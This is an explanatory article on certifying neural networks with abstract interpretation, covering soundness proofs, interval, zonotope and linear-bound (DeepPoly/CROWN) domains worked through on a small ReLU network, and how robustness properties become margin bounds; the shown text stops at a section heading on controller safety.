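# Certifying neural networks by abstract interpretation: how certifiers are specified, proved sound and run

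## What does it mean to certify a neural network by abstract interpretation?

Neural network certification uses a computer program to prove that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set, even an infinite one. Such a program is called a deep neural network (DNN) certifier. Certifiers are of interest because a slight change to an input can make a trained network give a wrong answer. This matters most where engineers want networks to control physical systems. For example, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks in *Reluplex*, all from an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and outputs advice on whether to turn.

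Many certifiers rest on abstract interpretation, a theory that computer scientists developed in the 1970s for analysing programs without running them. In their monograph *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), who build such tools, call it the most popular framework for analysing realistic networks efficiently. Such a certifier describes the whole input set and carries that description through the network one operation at a time. It ends with an enclosure, a set that contains every output the network can produce from those inputs. If every member of the enclosure meets the requirement, so does every real output.

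### The network as a graph

A feed-forward network is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes, called neurons, each hold one real number. The input neurons receive their numbers from outside the network, such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings. Every other neuron computes its number from the neurons that have edges into it, usually by one of two operations. An affine neuron computes a weighted sum, n = b + w1·n1 + … + wk·nk, where the weights w and the bias b are constants set by training. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron computes ReLU(n1) = max(0, n1). Without ReLUs or another nonlinear function, the whole network would compute a single affine function of its inputs.

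Designers usually arrange neurons in layers, but the graph is enough to define what the network computes. Because the graph has no cycles, we can order the neurons so that each comes after all of its inputs. Running the network is then equivalent to running a program without loops that assigns each neuron a value once. This program computes a function f from an input vector to an output vector. In a classifier, each output neuron corresponds to one class, and the network predicts the class with the largest output.

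A network small enough to work through by hand will serve as the running example. Its inputs x1 and x2 both lie in [−1, 1], and it computes

h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 − x2

r1 = ReLU(h1), r2 = ReLU(h2)

y = r1 + r2

For the input x1 = 0.5, x2 = −0.2, the affine neurons give h1 = 0.3 and h2 = 0.7. The ReLUs leave both unchanged, and y = 1.

The exact range of y takes only a few lines. Each ReLU contributes either 0 or its input, whichever is larger, so the sum of the two is the largest of the four numbers 0, h1, h2 and h1 + h2. Since h1 + h2 = 2·x1,

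y = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1).

When both inputs are between −1 and 1, none of the four terms can exceed 2, and the first term keeps y from falling below 0. Setting x2 = 0 gives y = 2·max(0, x1), which takes every value from 0 to 2 as x1 goes from 0 to 1, so the true output range is [0, 2].

### Properties, and the limits of testing

A program that computes factorials can be checked against the mathematical definition of a factorial. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that recognising a cat in a picture has no such definition, and that people train networks for such tasks because they cannot write one down. Researchers therefore use certifiers to prove narrower requirements that they can state exactly.

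A property is a pair (φ, ψ). The precondition φ is a set of inputs, and the postcondition ψ is the set of outputs the user will accept. The property holds when f(φ) ⊆ ψ, where f(φ) is the set of all outputs f(x) with x in φ. A counterexample is an input x in φ whose output f(x) is outside ψ, and one is enough to disprove the property.

The most studied property is local robustness, the requirement that small changes to a particular input do not change its classification. Take an image x0 that the network correctly assigns to class t. Then φ contains every image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of x0 by at most ε, and ψ contains every output vector whose entry for t is larger than all its other entries. Albarghouthi's example is a 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white and ε = 0.1. This property is local because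 φ contains only inputs close to a single example. Other properties are global and do not refer to any example. One requirement on the collision avoidance networks is that when the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft is fast and the intruder is slow, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 (the network recommends the action with the lowest score).

The usual way to check such a claim is to run the network on many inputs from φ and look at the outputs. This can find a counterexample but cannot prove the property, because φ contains infinitely many real vectors. A computer can represent only finitely many of them, but that still leaves far too many images within 0.1 of a given digit to run them all.

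Testing can miss a violation even in two dimensions. The claim that y ≤ 1.9 for the example network is false, since y reaches 2. The inputs that violate it form a thin strip along the edge x1 = 1, covering about 2.6 per cent of the input square. Ten points drawn at random will all miss the strip about 77 per cent of the time. A few hundred points would almost certainly expose this error. But in 784 dimensions the violating region can be a far smaller fraction of φ, and no number of passed tests shows that the region is empty.

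### Computing with sets

To cover all of φ at once, a certifier has to compute with sets of inputs, and abstract interpretation is a systematic way to do so. Cousot and Cousot (1977) introduced it in *Abstract interpretation* as a single account of many seemingly unrelated techniques for analysing programs. Much of their mathematics deals with loops, where finding facts about a program means solving equations that depend on one another. A feed-forward network has no loops, so certifiers need only a considerably simpler part of the theory.

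Abstract interpretation begins with concrete sets, which are sets of values that neurons can take. We extend any operation f on numbers to a concrete set c by applying f to every member, so f(c) = {f(x) : x in c}. The result is exact, but c is generally infinite, so a program cannot list its members.

An abstract element is a finite description of a set of concrete values. The concretization function γ maps each abstract element a to the set γ(a) of all values that fit the description. An abstract domain is the family of descriptions that a certifier can use. Practical domains include intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds. A much cruder domain might describe a neuron only as "at least 0", "at most 0" or "any number". In that domain, γ("at least 0") is the set of all non-negative real numbers.

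An abstract transformer f♯ is the version of an operation f that works on descriptions. For addition in the crude domain, two inputs that are "at least 0" give an output that is "at least 0". If one input is "at least 0" and the other is "at most 0", the transformer must return "any number", because the sign of the sum depends on the sizes of the inputs, which the descriptions don't include. For ReLU, the input "any number" gives the output "at least 0".

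A transformer is useful for proofs only if it never leaves out a value that the operation can produce. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, define this requirement, soundness, as follows. For every abstract element a and every concrete set c,

if c ⊆ γ(a), then f(c) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)).

If the description a covers the inputs, then f♯(a) covers the outputs. The ReLU transformer above meets this condition because ReLU never returns a negative number. A transformer that returned "at most 0" for the same input would fail it, because ReLU(3) = 3.

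The soundness condition requires f♯(a) to cover every value that f can produce from the inputs that a represents, but allows it to include values that f never produces. A transformer that always returned "any number" would be sound but would prove almost nothing. Designers therefore also care about precision, which is how tightly γ(f♯(a)) fits around the true outputs. Greater precision generally takes more computing time and memory.

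### From one operation to the whole network

Soundness of each transformer is enough to make the analysis of the entire network sound. List the network's operations as f1, …, fk, in an order that respects the edges of the graph. Treat each operation as a step that adds one neuron's value to a record of all the values so far, so that later neurons can still refer to earlier ones. Let c0 be the input set φ, and choose an abstract element a0 with c0 ⊆ γ(a0). Now define, for each step i,

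c_i = f_i(c_(i−1)) and a_i = f_i♯(a_(i−1)).

The choice of a_0 ensures that c_0 ⊆ γ(a_0). If c_(i−1) ⊆ γ(a_(i−1)), then c_i ⊆ γ(a_i) because f_i♯ is sound. By induction, c_k ⊆ γ(a_k). If we keep only the output neurons from the final record and write a_out for their description, we get f(φ) ⊆ γ(a_out).

A designer proves one fact for each kind of operation, and the induction extends these facts to every network built from those operations, however many it contains and whatever its weights. Albarghouthi traces this pattern to Alan Turing, who in 1949 showed that a factorial routine was correct by proving a lemma for each instruction and combining the lemmas. Researchers have usually written a certifier's proof for each operation by hand, but Singh, Sarita and colleagues built a tool to automate these proofs.

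### "Proved" and "unknown"

Finally, the certifier checks whether the enclosure lies within the postcondition, which Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) write as γ(a_out) ⊆ ψ in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*. If it does, the two inclusions give f(φ) ⊆ γ(a_out) ⊆ ψ, and the certifier returns "proved".

If the check fails, the certifier answers "unknown", which means the claim may be true or false. Some member of the enclosure lies outside ψ, but the network may never produce that value. Suppose a sound analysis of the example network ends with an enclosure for y that contains 2.5, which no input in the square produces. The certifier then answers "unknown" both for y ≤ 2, which is true, and for y ≤ 1.9, which is false.

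To disprove a property, someone has to run the network on an actual input in φ and show that the output violates the property. Singh, Laurel and colleagues therefore describe a full verifier as having three possible results: a certificate that others can check, a counterexample, or "unknown". A search for counterexamples or a second attempt with a more precise domain can supplement the abstract analysis. Perfecting each transformer separately has limits. Even when a domain has a best transformer for each of two operations, meaning that no other sound transformer is more precise, applying the two in sequence may not give the best result that the domain allows for the combination.

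In program analysis, a warning about a fault that cannot occur is a false alarm. Patrick Cousot's web page *Abstract Interpretation* also calls this a false positive. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network predictions, uses "positive" and "negative" the opposite way. There, a false positive would be a certified property that does not hold, and a false negative is a true property that the verifier fails to prove.

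### Sound methods and complete methods

A certifier is sound if every property it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Certifiers based on abstract interpretation are sound but, in general, incomplete.

No tool can be sound, complete and certain to finish on all computer programs, because the problem is undecidable. The problem is more tractable for feed-forward ReLU networks, and exact methods exist. One method uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether any assignment of values satisfies a logical formula that includes arithmetic. Another uses a MILP (mixed-integer linear programming) solver, which handles linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers; a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU's input is positive. Both methods encode the network exactly and search for an input in φ whose output lies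 outside ψ. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the property is proved.

The drawback is the number of cases. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns 0, so the example network, with two ReLUs, has up to four cases, one for each term in the formula for y. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n cases. Each of the collision avoidance networks has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to about 2 × 10^90 cases. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time.

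Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, avoids most of the case analysis in practice. It extends the simplex algorithm, the standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. During the search, it allows values that break a ReLU's rule, repairs them step by step, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repair is not enough. They used it to prove several properties of the collision avoidance networks, which were about ten times larger than any network earlier methods had verified.

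Abstract interpretation gives up completeness to handle larger networks. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues report running DeepPoly, a certifier that uses linear bounds, to completion on an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. This can be compared only roughly with Reluplex, because the two papers are nine years apart and a completed analysis gives only an enclosure, which may be too loose to prove the property. Users can sometimes combine the two approaches. Albarghouthi describes a technique by Tjeng and colleagues that first computes sound bounds that take little compute on the input of every ReLU. Where the bounds show that the input is always positive or always negative, a linear function can replace the ReLU, and the exact solver has one fewer case split to make.

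## How do intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds enclose a network's outputs?

A certifier for ReLU networks needs two abstract transformers, one for affine neurons and one for ReLU neurons. Their form depends on what the abstract domain records. The interval domain records a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Zonotopes also record how neurons vary together, and linear bounds limit each neuron by linear expressions in earlier neurons. A domain that records more usually gives a tighter enclosure, but it can give a worse bound, as the example network shows.

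ReLU is the harder of the two operations. Suppose the certifier has shown that a ReLU's input h lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the output r equals h, and if u ≤ 0, r equals 0. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable, and the transformer has to cover pieces of both lines, r = 0 and r = h, with one simple shape. Both ReLUs in the example network are unstable, because h1 and h2 range over [−2, 2].

### Intervals

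The interval domain, also called Box, gives each neuron a range [l, u]. Neural network researchers usually call the method interval bound propagation (IBP).

Take an affine neuron n = b + w1·n1 + … + wk·nk, where each ni lies in [li, ui]. The sum is smallest when every term is smallest. A term with a positive weight is smallest at the lower bound of its input, and a term with a negative weight is smallest at the upper bound. The transformer therefore computes

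l = b + Σ (wi·li if wi ≥ 0, otherwise wi·ui)

u = b + Σ (wi·ui if wi ≥ 0, otherwise wi·li).

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its smallest and largest outputs over an input range [l, u] occur at l and u. Its interval transformer therefore returns [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The same argument applies to sigmoid and tanh, two S-shaped functions that some networks use in place of ReLU.

In the example network, both weights of h1 are 1, so h1 lies in [−1 − 1, 1 + 1] = [−2, 2]. The weight of x2 in h2 is −1, so the lower bound of h2 uses the upper bound of x2, which gives −1 − 1 = −2. The upper bound of h2 uses the lower bound of x2, which gives 1 − (−1) = 2. Each ReLU output then lies in [0, 2], and adding the two ranges gives [0, 4] for y.

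The lower bound is exact, but the upper bound is twice the true maximum. For y to equal 4, r1 and r2 would both have to equal 2 at the same input. r1 reaches 2 only at x1 = x2 = 1, where r2 = 0, and r2 reaches 2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, where r1 = 0. The intervals do not record that r1 and r2 depend on the same inputs, so the transformer for y must allow every combination of their values. Each transformer is as precise as the domain allows, so the loss of precision comes from applying them in sequence.

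Programs usually carry out the affine step with a centre c = (l + u)/2 and a radius ρ = (u − l)/2 for each neuron. For a layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b, the new values are

c′ = W·c + b and ρ′ = |W|·ρ,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The radius rule works because reversing the sign of a weight does not change how far its term can move. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, note that this form needs two matrix multiplications per layer instead of four. The whole analysis costs about as much as running the network twice.

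Their paper also changed how researchers regarded intervals. The interval enclosure is often too loose to prove anything about an arbitrary network, but training can adjust the weights to make it tight. At each training step, Gowal and colleagues computed a worst case from the intervals, taking the lower bound of the correct class's score and the upper bound of every other score. They then minimised κ times the ordinary training loss plus (1 − κ) times the loss on this worst case. They started with κ = 1 and perturbation size ε = 0, then gradually lowered κ to 1/2 and raised ε to its target.

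On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this reduced the best verified error at ε = 8/255 from 78.22 to 67.96 per cent. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it reduced the best verified error at ε = 0.3 from 19.32 to 8.05 per cent. Verified error is the share of test images for which the verifier could not rule out a wrong classification. Gowal and colleagues measured it using an exact MILP solver with a time limit, so these figures reflect the networks' robustness, and a certifier using only intervals might have proved fewer cases.

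### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes every neuron in terms of a common set of unknowns called noise variables. Each neuron has an affine form

n = a0 + a1·ε1 + … + ap·εp, with every εi in [−1, 1].

The number a0 is the centre, and the coefficients a1, …, ap determine how far each noise variable can move the neuron's value from it. If two neurons have nonzero coefficients for the same εi, their values vary together. The zonotope is the set of all joint values that the neurons take as the noise variables run over their ranges. It is a polytope (a shape with flat sides) that is symmetric about its centre.

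An input neuron with range [l, u] starts as (l + u)/2 + ((u − l)/2)·ε, with a noise variable of its own. To read off a neuron's range, the certifier sets every noise variable to whichever of −1 and 1 gives the extreme value, which yields

[a0 − (|a1| + … + |ap|), a0 + (|a1| + … + |ap|)].

The affine transformer multiplies each input's form by its weight and adds the results, coefficient by coefficient. This is exact because an affine combination of affine forms is also an affine form.

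In the example network, x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so h1 = ε1 + ε2 and h2 = ε1 − ε2. If a neuron added h1 and h2 directly, its form would be 2·ε1 with range [−2, 2], because the two ε2 terms cancel. Intervals would give [−4, 4] for the same sum.

For an unstable ReLU, the transformer must place r between two parallel lines. Because the lines share a slope λ, r can keep the noise variables of h, and one new noise variable covers the distance between the lines. Singh, Gehr and colleagues derived the slope that makes the enclosed region smallest in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), and built the DeepZ certifier around it.

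To follow the derivation, fix a slope λ between 0 and 1 and consider the difference ReLU(h) − λh as h runs from l to u. For negative h, the difference is −λh, which falls from −λl to 0. For positive h, it is (1 − λ)h, which rises from 0 to (1 − λ)u. The smallest difference is therefore 0, and the largest is whichever of −λl and (1 − λ)u is greater. This means that r lies between λh and λh + d, where

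d = max(−λl, (1 − λ)u).

In the plane of h against r, this region is a parallelogram with area d·(u − l). As λ increases, −λl grows and (1 − λ)u shrinks, so d is smallest when they are equal. Solving −λl = (1 − λ)u gives λ = u/(u − l), and then d = −ul/(u − l). Writing μ for half of d, the transformer is

r = λh + μ + μ·ε_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

As ε_new goes from −1 to 1, r moves from the lower line to the upper one.

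Both ReLUs in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2. Their affine forms are

r1 = 1/2 + ε1/2 + ε2/2 + ε3/2

r2 = 1/2 + ε1/2 − ε2/2 + ε4/2

y = r1 + r2 = 1 + ε1 + ε3/2 + ε4/2.

The range of y is 1 ± 2, or [−1, 3]. The upper bound is tighter than the interval result because ε2 cancels, but the lower bound is looser. The form for r1 has the range [−1, 2], even though a ReLU never returns a negative number, because the lower line λh is below 0 when h is negative.

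The minimum-area rule is applied to one ReLU at a time, so it may not give the tightest output range. In the example network, any common slope λ from 0 to 1/2 gives y the range [−2λ, 4 − 2λ], so changing the slope shifts the range but leaves its width at 4. Setting λ = 0 gives [0, 4], the same range as intervals, and λ = 1/2 gives DeepZ's [−1, 3].

No zonotope transformer for an unstable ReLU is best in every case. Singh, Laurel and colleagues explain that a best transformer would have to return the intersection of the outputs of all sound transformers, but the intersection of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope. Designers therefore have to choose a transformer by a rule of thumb, such as comparing areas.

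The ReLU transformer takes time proportional to the number of noise variables. Each unstable ReLU adds one, so DeepZ slows down as the input set grows and more neurons become unstable. In a network with L layers of n neurons in which every ReLU is unstable, layer k has roughly k·n noise variables. Multiplying its n × n weight matrix by their coefficients takes about k·n³ operations, for a total of order L²n³ over all layers.

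Gehr and colleagues had earlier used zonotopes for networks in a certifier called AI2, but its general-purpose ReLU transformer was slower and less precise than DeepZ's. Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on networks that they had trained to resist attack. On a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, it proved 97 per cent of the MNIST robustness properties at ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. On a network with 34,688 hidden neurons, it also proved 97 per cent at ε = 0.1, but larger input sets reduced the share to 79 per cent at ε = 0.2 and 37 per cent at ε = 0.3.

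### Linear bounds

The two lines around an unstable ReLU do not have to be parallel. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, dropped this restriction in DeepPoly, which gives each neuron n an abstract shape with four parts, (l, u, L, U). The numbers l and u are concrete bounds, as in the interval domain. L and U are polyhedral expressions, that is, affine combinations of earlier neurons. The shape states that

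l ≤ n ≤ u and L ≤ n ≤ U.

For an affine neuron, L and U both equal the neuron's own formula, b + w1·n1 + … + wk·nk, so this step loses no precision. Computing tight values for l and u takes more work, and DeepPoly does it by backsubstitution, described below.

For a ReLU with l ≥ 0, the transformer sets L = U = h, and for one with u ≤ 0, it sets every part of the shape to 0. If the ReLU is unstable, the upper expression is the straight line through the two ends of its graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

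r ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

ReLU is convex, so its graph over [l, u] never rises above the segment joining its endpoints. No other linear upper bound is lower anywhere on [l, u], because every such bound must pass on or above both endpoints.

There is more freedom below. Any line r ≥ λh with λ between 0 and 1 is sound. If h is negative, λh is at most 0, which is the ReLU's output. If h is positive, λh is at most h, which is again the output. DeepPoly uses either 0 or h, and chooses the one that leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. With a lower bound of 0, the region is a triangle of area u(u − l)/2. With a lower bound of h, its area is −l(u − l)/2. The rule is therefore

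r ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l, and r ≥ h if u > −l.

Among slopes from 0 to 1, the smallest area is always attained at 0 or 1. The area for slope λ is (u − l)·(λ·(−l) + (1 − λ)·u)/2, which is linear in λ, so it reaches its minimum at an endpoint.

DeepPoly's triangle also never has a larger area than DeepZ's parallelogram. Let m be the smaller of u and −l, and M the larger. The triangle's area is m(m + M)/2 and the parallelogram's is −ul = mM. Since m ≤ M, the triangle is smaller unless u = −l, when the areas are equal. A zonotope cannot represent the triangle, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre and a triangle is not.

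Using both lower bounds at once would give a tighter region than either alone, but it would multiply the number of bounds at later affine neurons. In the example, each ReLU would have two lower bounds, 0 and its input, so y = r1 + r2 would have four: 0, h1, h2 and h1 + h2, which are the terms in the exact formula for y. A neuron that adds p unstable ReLUs with positive weights could have 2^p lower bounds. Keeping only one per neuron avoids this growth.

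When DeepPoly chooses h as the lower expression L, its original definition sets the concrete lower bound of r to l rather than 0, even though a ReLU's output cannot be negative. In that definition, the concretization γ uses only the polyhedral expressions, and the concrete bounds must contain every value those expressions allow. L = h allows negative values of r, so a concrete bound of 0 would violate this requirement. Singh, Sarita and colleagues use a definition in which γ imposes all four bounds together, so 0 would be a valid concrete bound. Their version of DeepPoly always uses 0 as the lower expression for an unstable ReLU, which is simpler than the area rule and equally sound.

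### Backsubstitution

To compute the concrete bounds of an affine neuron, backsubstitution replaces each neuron in its expression with that neuron's polyhedral bound, layer by layer, until only input neurons remain. It uses concrete bounds only at the end. Interval arithmetic on the neurons just before the affine neuron would also give concrete bounds, but it would lose the same information that IBP loses.

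Suppose the current upper bound for some neuron is

c0 + c1·n1 + … + ck·nk.

To keep this a valid upper bound, the certifier replaces ni by its upper expression U if ci ≥ 0, and by its lower expression L if ci < 0. Each replacement never lowers the value. For a lower bound, the certifier reverses these choices. After each round, it adds up the coefficients of any neuron that appears more than once, so terms can cancel.

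The network in Singh and colleagues' own demonstration of DeepPoly begins with the same neurons as the example network. Since u = −l = 2 for both ReLUs, the area rule gives

0 ≤ r1 ≤ h1/2 + 1 and 0 ≤ r2 ≤ h2/2 + 1.

The upper bound of y then develops as follows:

y ≤ r1 + r2

y ≤ h1/2 + h2/2 + 2 (replacing r1 and r2)

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 (replacing h1 and h2)

y ≤ 3 (since x1 ≤ 1).

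For the lower bound, replacing r1 and r2 by 0 gives y ≥ 0 at once. The enclosure is [0, 3].

The bound improves here only when the certifier continues to the input layer, where x2 cancels. If it stopped at the first line and used r1 ≤ 2 and r2 ≤ 2, or at the second line and used h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 2, it would get 4.

If another neuron computes d = r1 − r2, the coefficient of r2 is negative. The upper bound on d therefore uses the upper expression for r1 and the lower expression for r2, which gives d ≤ h1/2 + 1 − 0 = x1/2 + x2/2 + 1 ≤ 2. The lower bound uses the lower expression for r1 and the upper expression for r2, which gives d ≥ 0 − (h2/2 + 1) = −x1/2 + x2/2 − 1 ≥ −2. The enclosure [−2, 2] is exact because d equals 2 at the input (1, 1) and −2 at (1, −1).

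The remaining error in y ≤ 3 comes from the upper lines. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both h1 and h2 equal 1, and each ReLU returns 1. The upper line gives 1.5 for each, so the bound on their sum is 3 instead of 2. No other straight line would help for either ReLU, because this one is already the lowest valid upper bound at every point. A certifier has to bound the two ReLUs jointly or split the input set to get below 3.

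Backsubstitution takes most of DeepPoly's running time. In a network with L layers of at most n neurons, bounding one neuron takes time of order n²L. The certifier needs concrete bounds l and u for every neuron that feeds a ReLU, because they determine which lines are valid. Bounding all n·L neurons therefore takes time of order n³L². The ReLU transformer takes constant time once l and u are available. Users can reduce the running time by stopping backsubstitution after a few layers and using concrete bounds there, or by substituting for only some of the neurons.

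### CROWN and CROWN-IBP

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents nearly the same method without the vocabulary of abstract domains. Its certifier, CROWN, bounds each activation function between two straight lines, then uses backsubstitution, written with matrices, to eliminate the functions one layer at a time, starting from the output.

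To compute the upper bound on the example network, CROWN starts with the coefficients of r1 and r2 in y, which are (1, 1). Both are positive, so it replaces each ReLU with its upper line, which has slope 1/2 and constant 1. This leaves coefficients (1/2, 1/2) on h1 and h2 and a total constant of 2. Multiplying these coefficients by the weight matrix of the layer below, which has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), gives (1, 0), so the bound is again x1 + 2.

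The last step has a closed formula. When each input can differ from a centre x0 by at most ε, the maximum of a linear function is its value at x0 plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Here x0 = (0, 0) and ε = 1, so the maximum is 2 + 1 = 3. If the input set is instead a Euclidean ball of radius ε, the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector replaces that sum.

DeepPoly and CROWN use the same upper line for an unstable ReLU and choose the lower line by the same area criterion, so Singh, Laurel and colleagues treat them as a single domain, DeepPoly/CROWN. The DeepPoly paper focuses on defining a domain, proving its transformers sound and accounting for floating-point rounding. The CROWN paper focuses on formulas for several kinds of input ball and for any activation function that two lines can enclose, and it also discusses quadratic bounds.

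The two published rules also differ when u = −l, where both candidates for the lower line leave the same area. DeepPoly then uses 0 and CROWN uses h. The example network falls exactly on this tie, and the choice has a visible effect. Using h for both ReLUs gives

y ≥ h1 + h2 = 2·x1 ≥ −2,

so CROWN's rule gives the enclosure [−2, 3] where DeepPoly's gives [0, 3].

A slope of 0 is not always the better choice. Suppose the network had one more neuron, z = y − 2·x1. The bound y ≥ 2·x1 gives z ≥ 0, which is exact, while y ≥ 0 gives only z ≥ −2·x1 ≥ −2. The better slope depends on how later neurons use the ReLU, a factor the area rule leaves out. Since every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, a certifier can also search for the slopes that give the tightest final bound.

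CROWN generalises the earlier certifier Fast-Lin, which uses the slope u/(u − l) for both lines. DeepZ uses the same parallel lines, which give x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 2 on the example network, so y lies in [−1, 3]. Consistent with this, Singh, Gehr and colleagues found that DeepZ and Fast-Lin had the same precision on a small MNIST network.

Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin by finding the largest perturbation size that each could certify, averaged over 100 images. CROWN certified sizes 19 to 21 per cent larger on an MNIST network and 26 per cent larger on a CIFAR-10 network. The two methods differed only in their choice of lower line, so that choice accounts for the gain. CROWN took between 1.7 and 2.3 times as long to run.

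CROWN's running time for m layers of n neurons is of order m²n³, the same as DeepPoly's. One factor of m is there because every hidden layer needs its own backward pass to find l and u for its ReLUs. CROWN-IBP avoids most of these passes by combining CROWN with IBP. It first runs IBP forward to get l and u for every hidden neuron, and uses them to set the lines around each ReLU. It then bounds the outputs with a single CROWN backward pass, which takes on the order of mn³ operations for n outputs and fewer when the network has only a few.

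However, interval bounds on deep layers can be much wider than CROWN's, so more ReLUs appear unstable and the lines fit less closely. In the example network, intervals give the exact ranges of h1 and h2, so CROWN-IBP gives the same upper bound of 3 as CROWN.

The mixture is used mainly for training. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports that CROWN-IBP outperformed IBP on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at every κ tested. The difference was clearest when training used only the worst-case loss (κ = 0) and ε increased quickly. Under those conditions, IBP failed to converge reliably on all the models.

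### Comparing the enclosures

For the example network, the bounds obtained before the final step show where the methods differ.

| Method | Bounds on y | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0 ≤ y ≤ 4 | [0, 4] |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 2 | [−1, 3] |
| Linear bounds, lower line 0 (DeepPoly) | 0 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 2 | [0, 3] |
| Linear bounds, lower line h (CROWN's rule at a tie) | 2·x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 2 | [−2, 3] |
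| Exact range | max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1) | [0, 2] |

Intervals and zonotopes are incomparable here: neither enclosure contains the other. Of the two, only intervals prove y ≥ 0 and only DeepZ proves y ≤ 3.5. Both enclosures contain every actual output, so their intersection, [0, 3], does too. A certifier that ran both would match DeepPoly on this network. None of the methods proves the true claim y ≤ 2.

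Zonotopes and DeepPoly's linear bounds are also incomparable as domains, since each can express shapes that the other cannot. DeepPoly can still express the two parallel lines that DeepZ places around a single ReLU. Singh, Laurel and colleagues report that DeepPoly is often more precise in practice.

Another small network illustrates the domains. Its inputs are x1 in [0, 0.6] and x2 in [0.1, 0.7], and its hidden layers are the same as in the example network, but it has two outputs, r1 + r2 + 0.5 and 2·r1 − r2 − 1. The aim is to prove that the first output is always larger. The output intervals, [0.6, 2.3] and [−1.3, 1.6], overlap, so comparing them does not prove this. Zonotopes give a lower bound of about 0.12 on the first output minus the second, and DeepPoly gives 0.2. Both bounds are positive, so both domains prove the claim.

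Intervals look weak in this comparison mostly because the outputs are bounded separately. Their difference simplifies to −r1 + 2·r2 + 1.5. With r1 in [0.1, 1.3] and r2 in [0, 0.5], interval arithmetic on this expression gives a lower bound of −1.3 + 0 + 1.5 = 0.2, which equals DeepPoly's bound and is tighter than the zonotope's.

Because intervals take so little time, many verifiers run them first and use a more expensive domain only for the properties that remain unproved.

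## How is a robustness or safety property turned into a bound, and what does a proof of it cover?

A certifier computes bounds on numbers, so a user has to restate each property as a claim about the sign or size of a number. For classification, the number is a margin. Let z_1, …, z_k be the output scores and t the correct class. The network predicts t when

z_t − z_j > 0 for every class j other than t.

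With ten classes there are nine margins. The certifier computes a lower bound on each margin over the whole input set, and it has a proof if all nine bounds are positive.

A margin is an affine function of the scores, so the certifier can append the margins to the network as a last affine layer. If the original last layer computes z = W·r + c, the margin for class j is

(W_t − W_j)·r + (c_t − c_j),

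where W_t is row t of W. The new layer therefore merges with the old one, and any neuron that contributes equally to both scores drops out before the certifier bounds anything.

To see why this matters, give the example network two outputs, a = r1 + r2 + 0.5 and b = r2. DeepPoly's separate bounds are a ≥ 0.5 and b ≤ 2, which do not show that a is larger. Tighter separate bounds would not help, because even the exact ranges, [0.5, 2.5] and [0, 2], overlap. The two extremes occur at different inputs: whenever a = 0.5, both ReLUs return 0 and so b = 0. The margin keeps the two outputs tied to the same input:

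a − b = r1 + r2 + 0.5 − r2 = r1 + 0.5 ≥ 0.5.

This proves that a > b on the whole square. The proof still needs a good lower bound on r1. Intervals and DeepPoly use r1 ≥ 0. DeepZ's form for r1 can be as low as −1, so its bound on the margin is −0.5 and DeepZ returns "unknown".

### Input sets

The usual input set for image robustness is an L∞ ball, which contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. This set is a box, clipped to the range of valid pixel values. Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds can all represent a box exactly, so the analysis loses no precision before the first layer.

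Other norms limit the total change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L1 norm is the sum of its absolute values. Within radius 1 of the origin, the largest value of h2 = x1 − x2 is 2 under L∞, √2 under L2 and 1 under L1. An ordinary zonotope cannot represent the L2 ball exactly, so enclosing the ball in one loses precision. Singh, Laurel and colleagues describe the multi-norm zonotope, which adds noise variables whose joint norm is limited.

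Rotating or scaling an image changes many pixels by large amounts, but a few parameters control the change. The input set contains every image produced by parameter values in a given range, and it is generally not a polyhedron. A certifier can enclose this set in a box. For each pixel of the new image, it computes where in the original the pixel's value comes from, then interpolates between the nearest original pixels, using interval arithmetic for both steps. If the scale varies by 2 per cent either way, the pixel at coordinates (1, 1) from the centre takes its value from a point whose coordinates each lie between 0.98 and 1.02. At (10, 10) the range is ten times as wide. The box also contains images in which different pixels are scaled by different amounts, which no real scaling produces. A proof for the box is still valid for every scaled image, but these extra images make it harder to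 obtain.

### Safety properties of a controller

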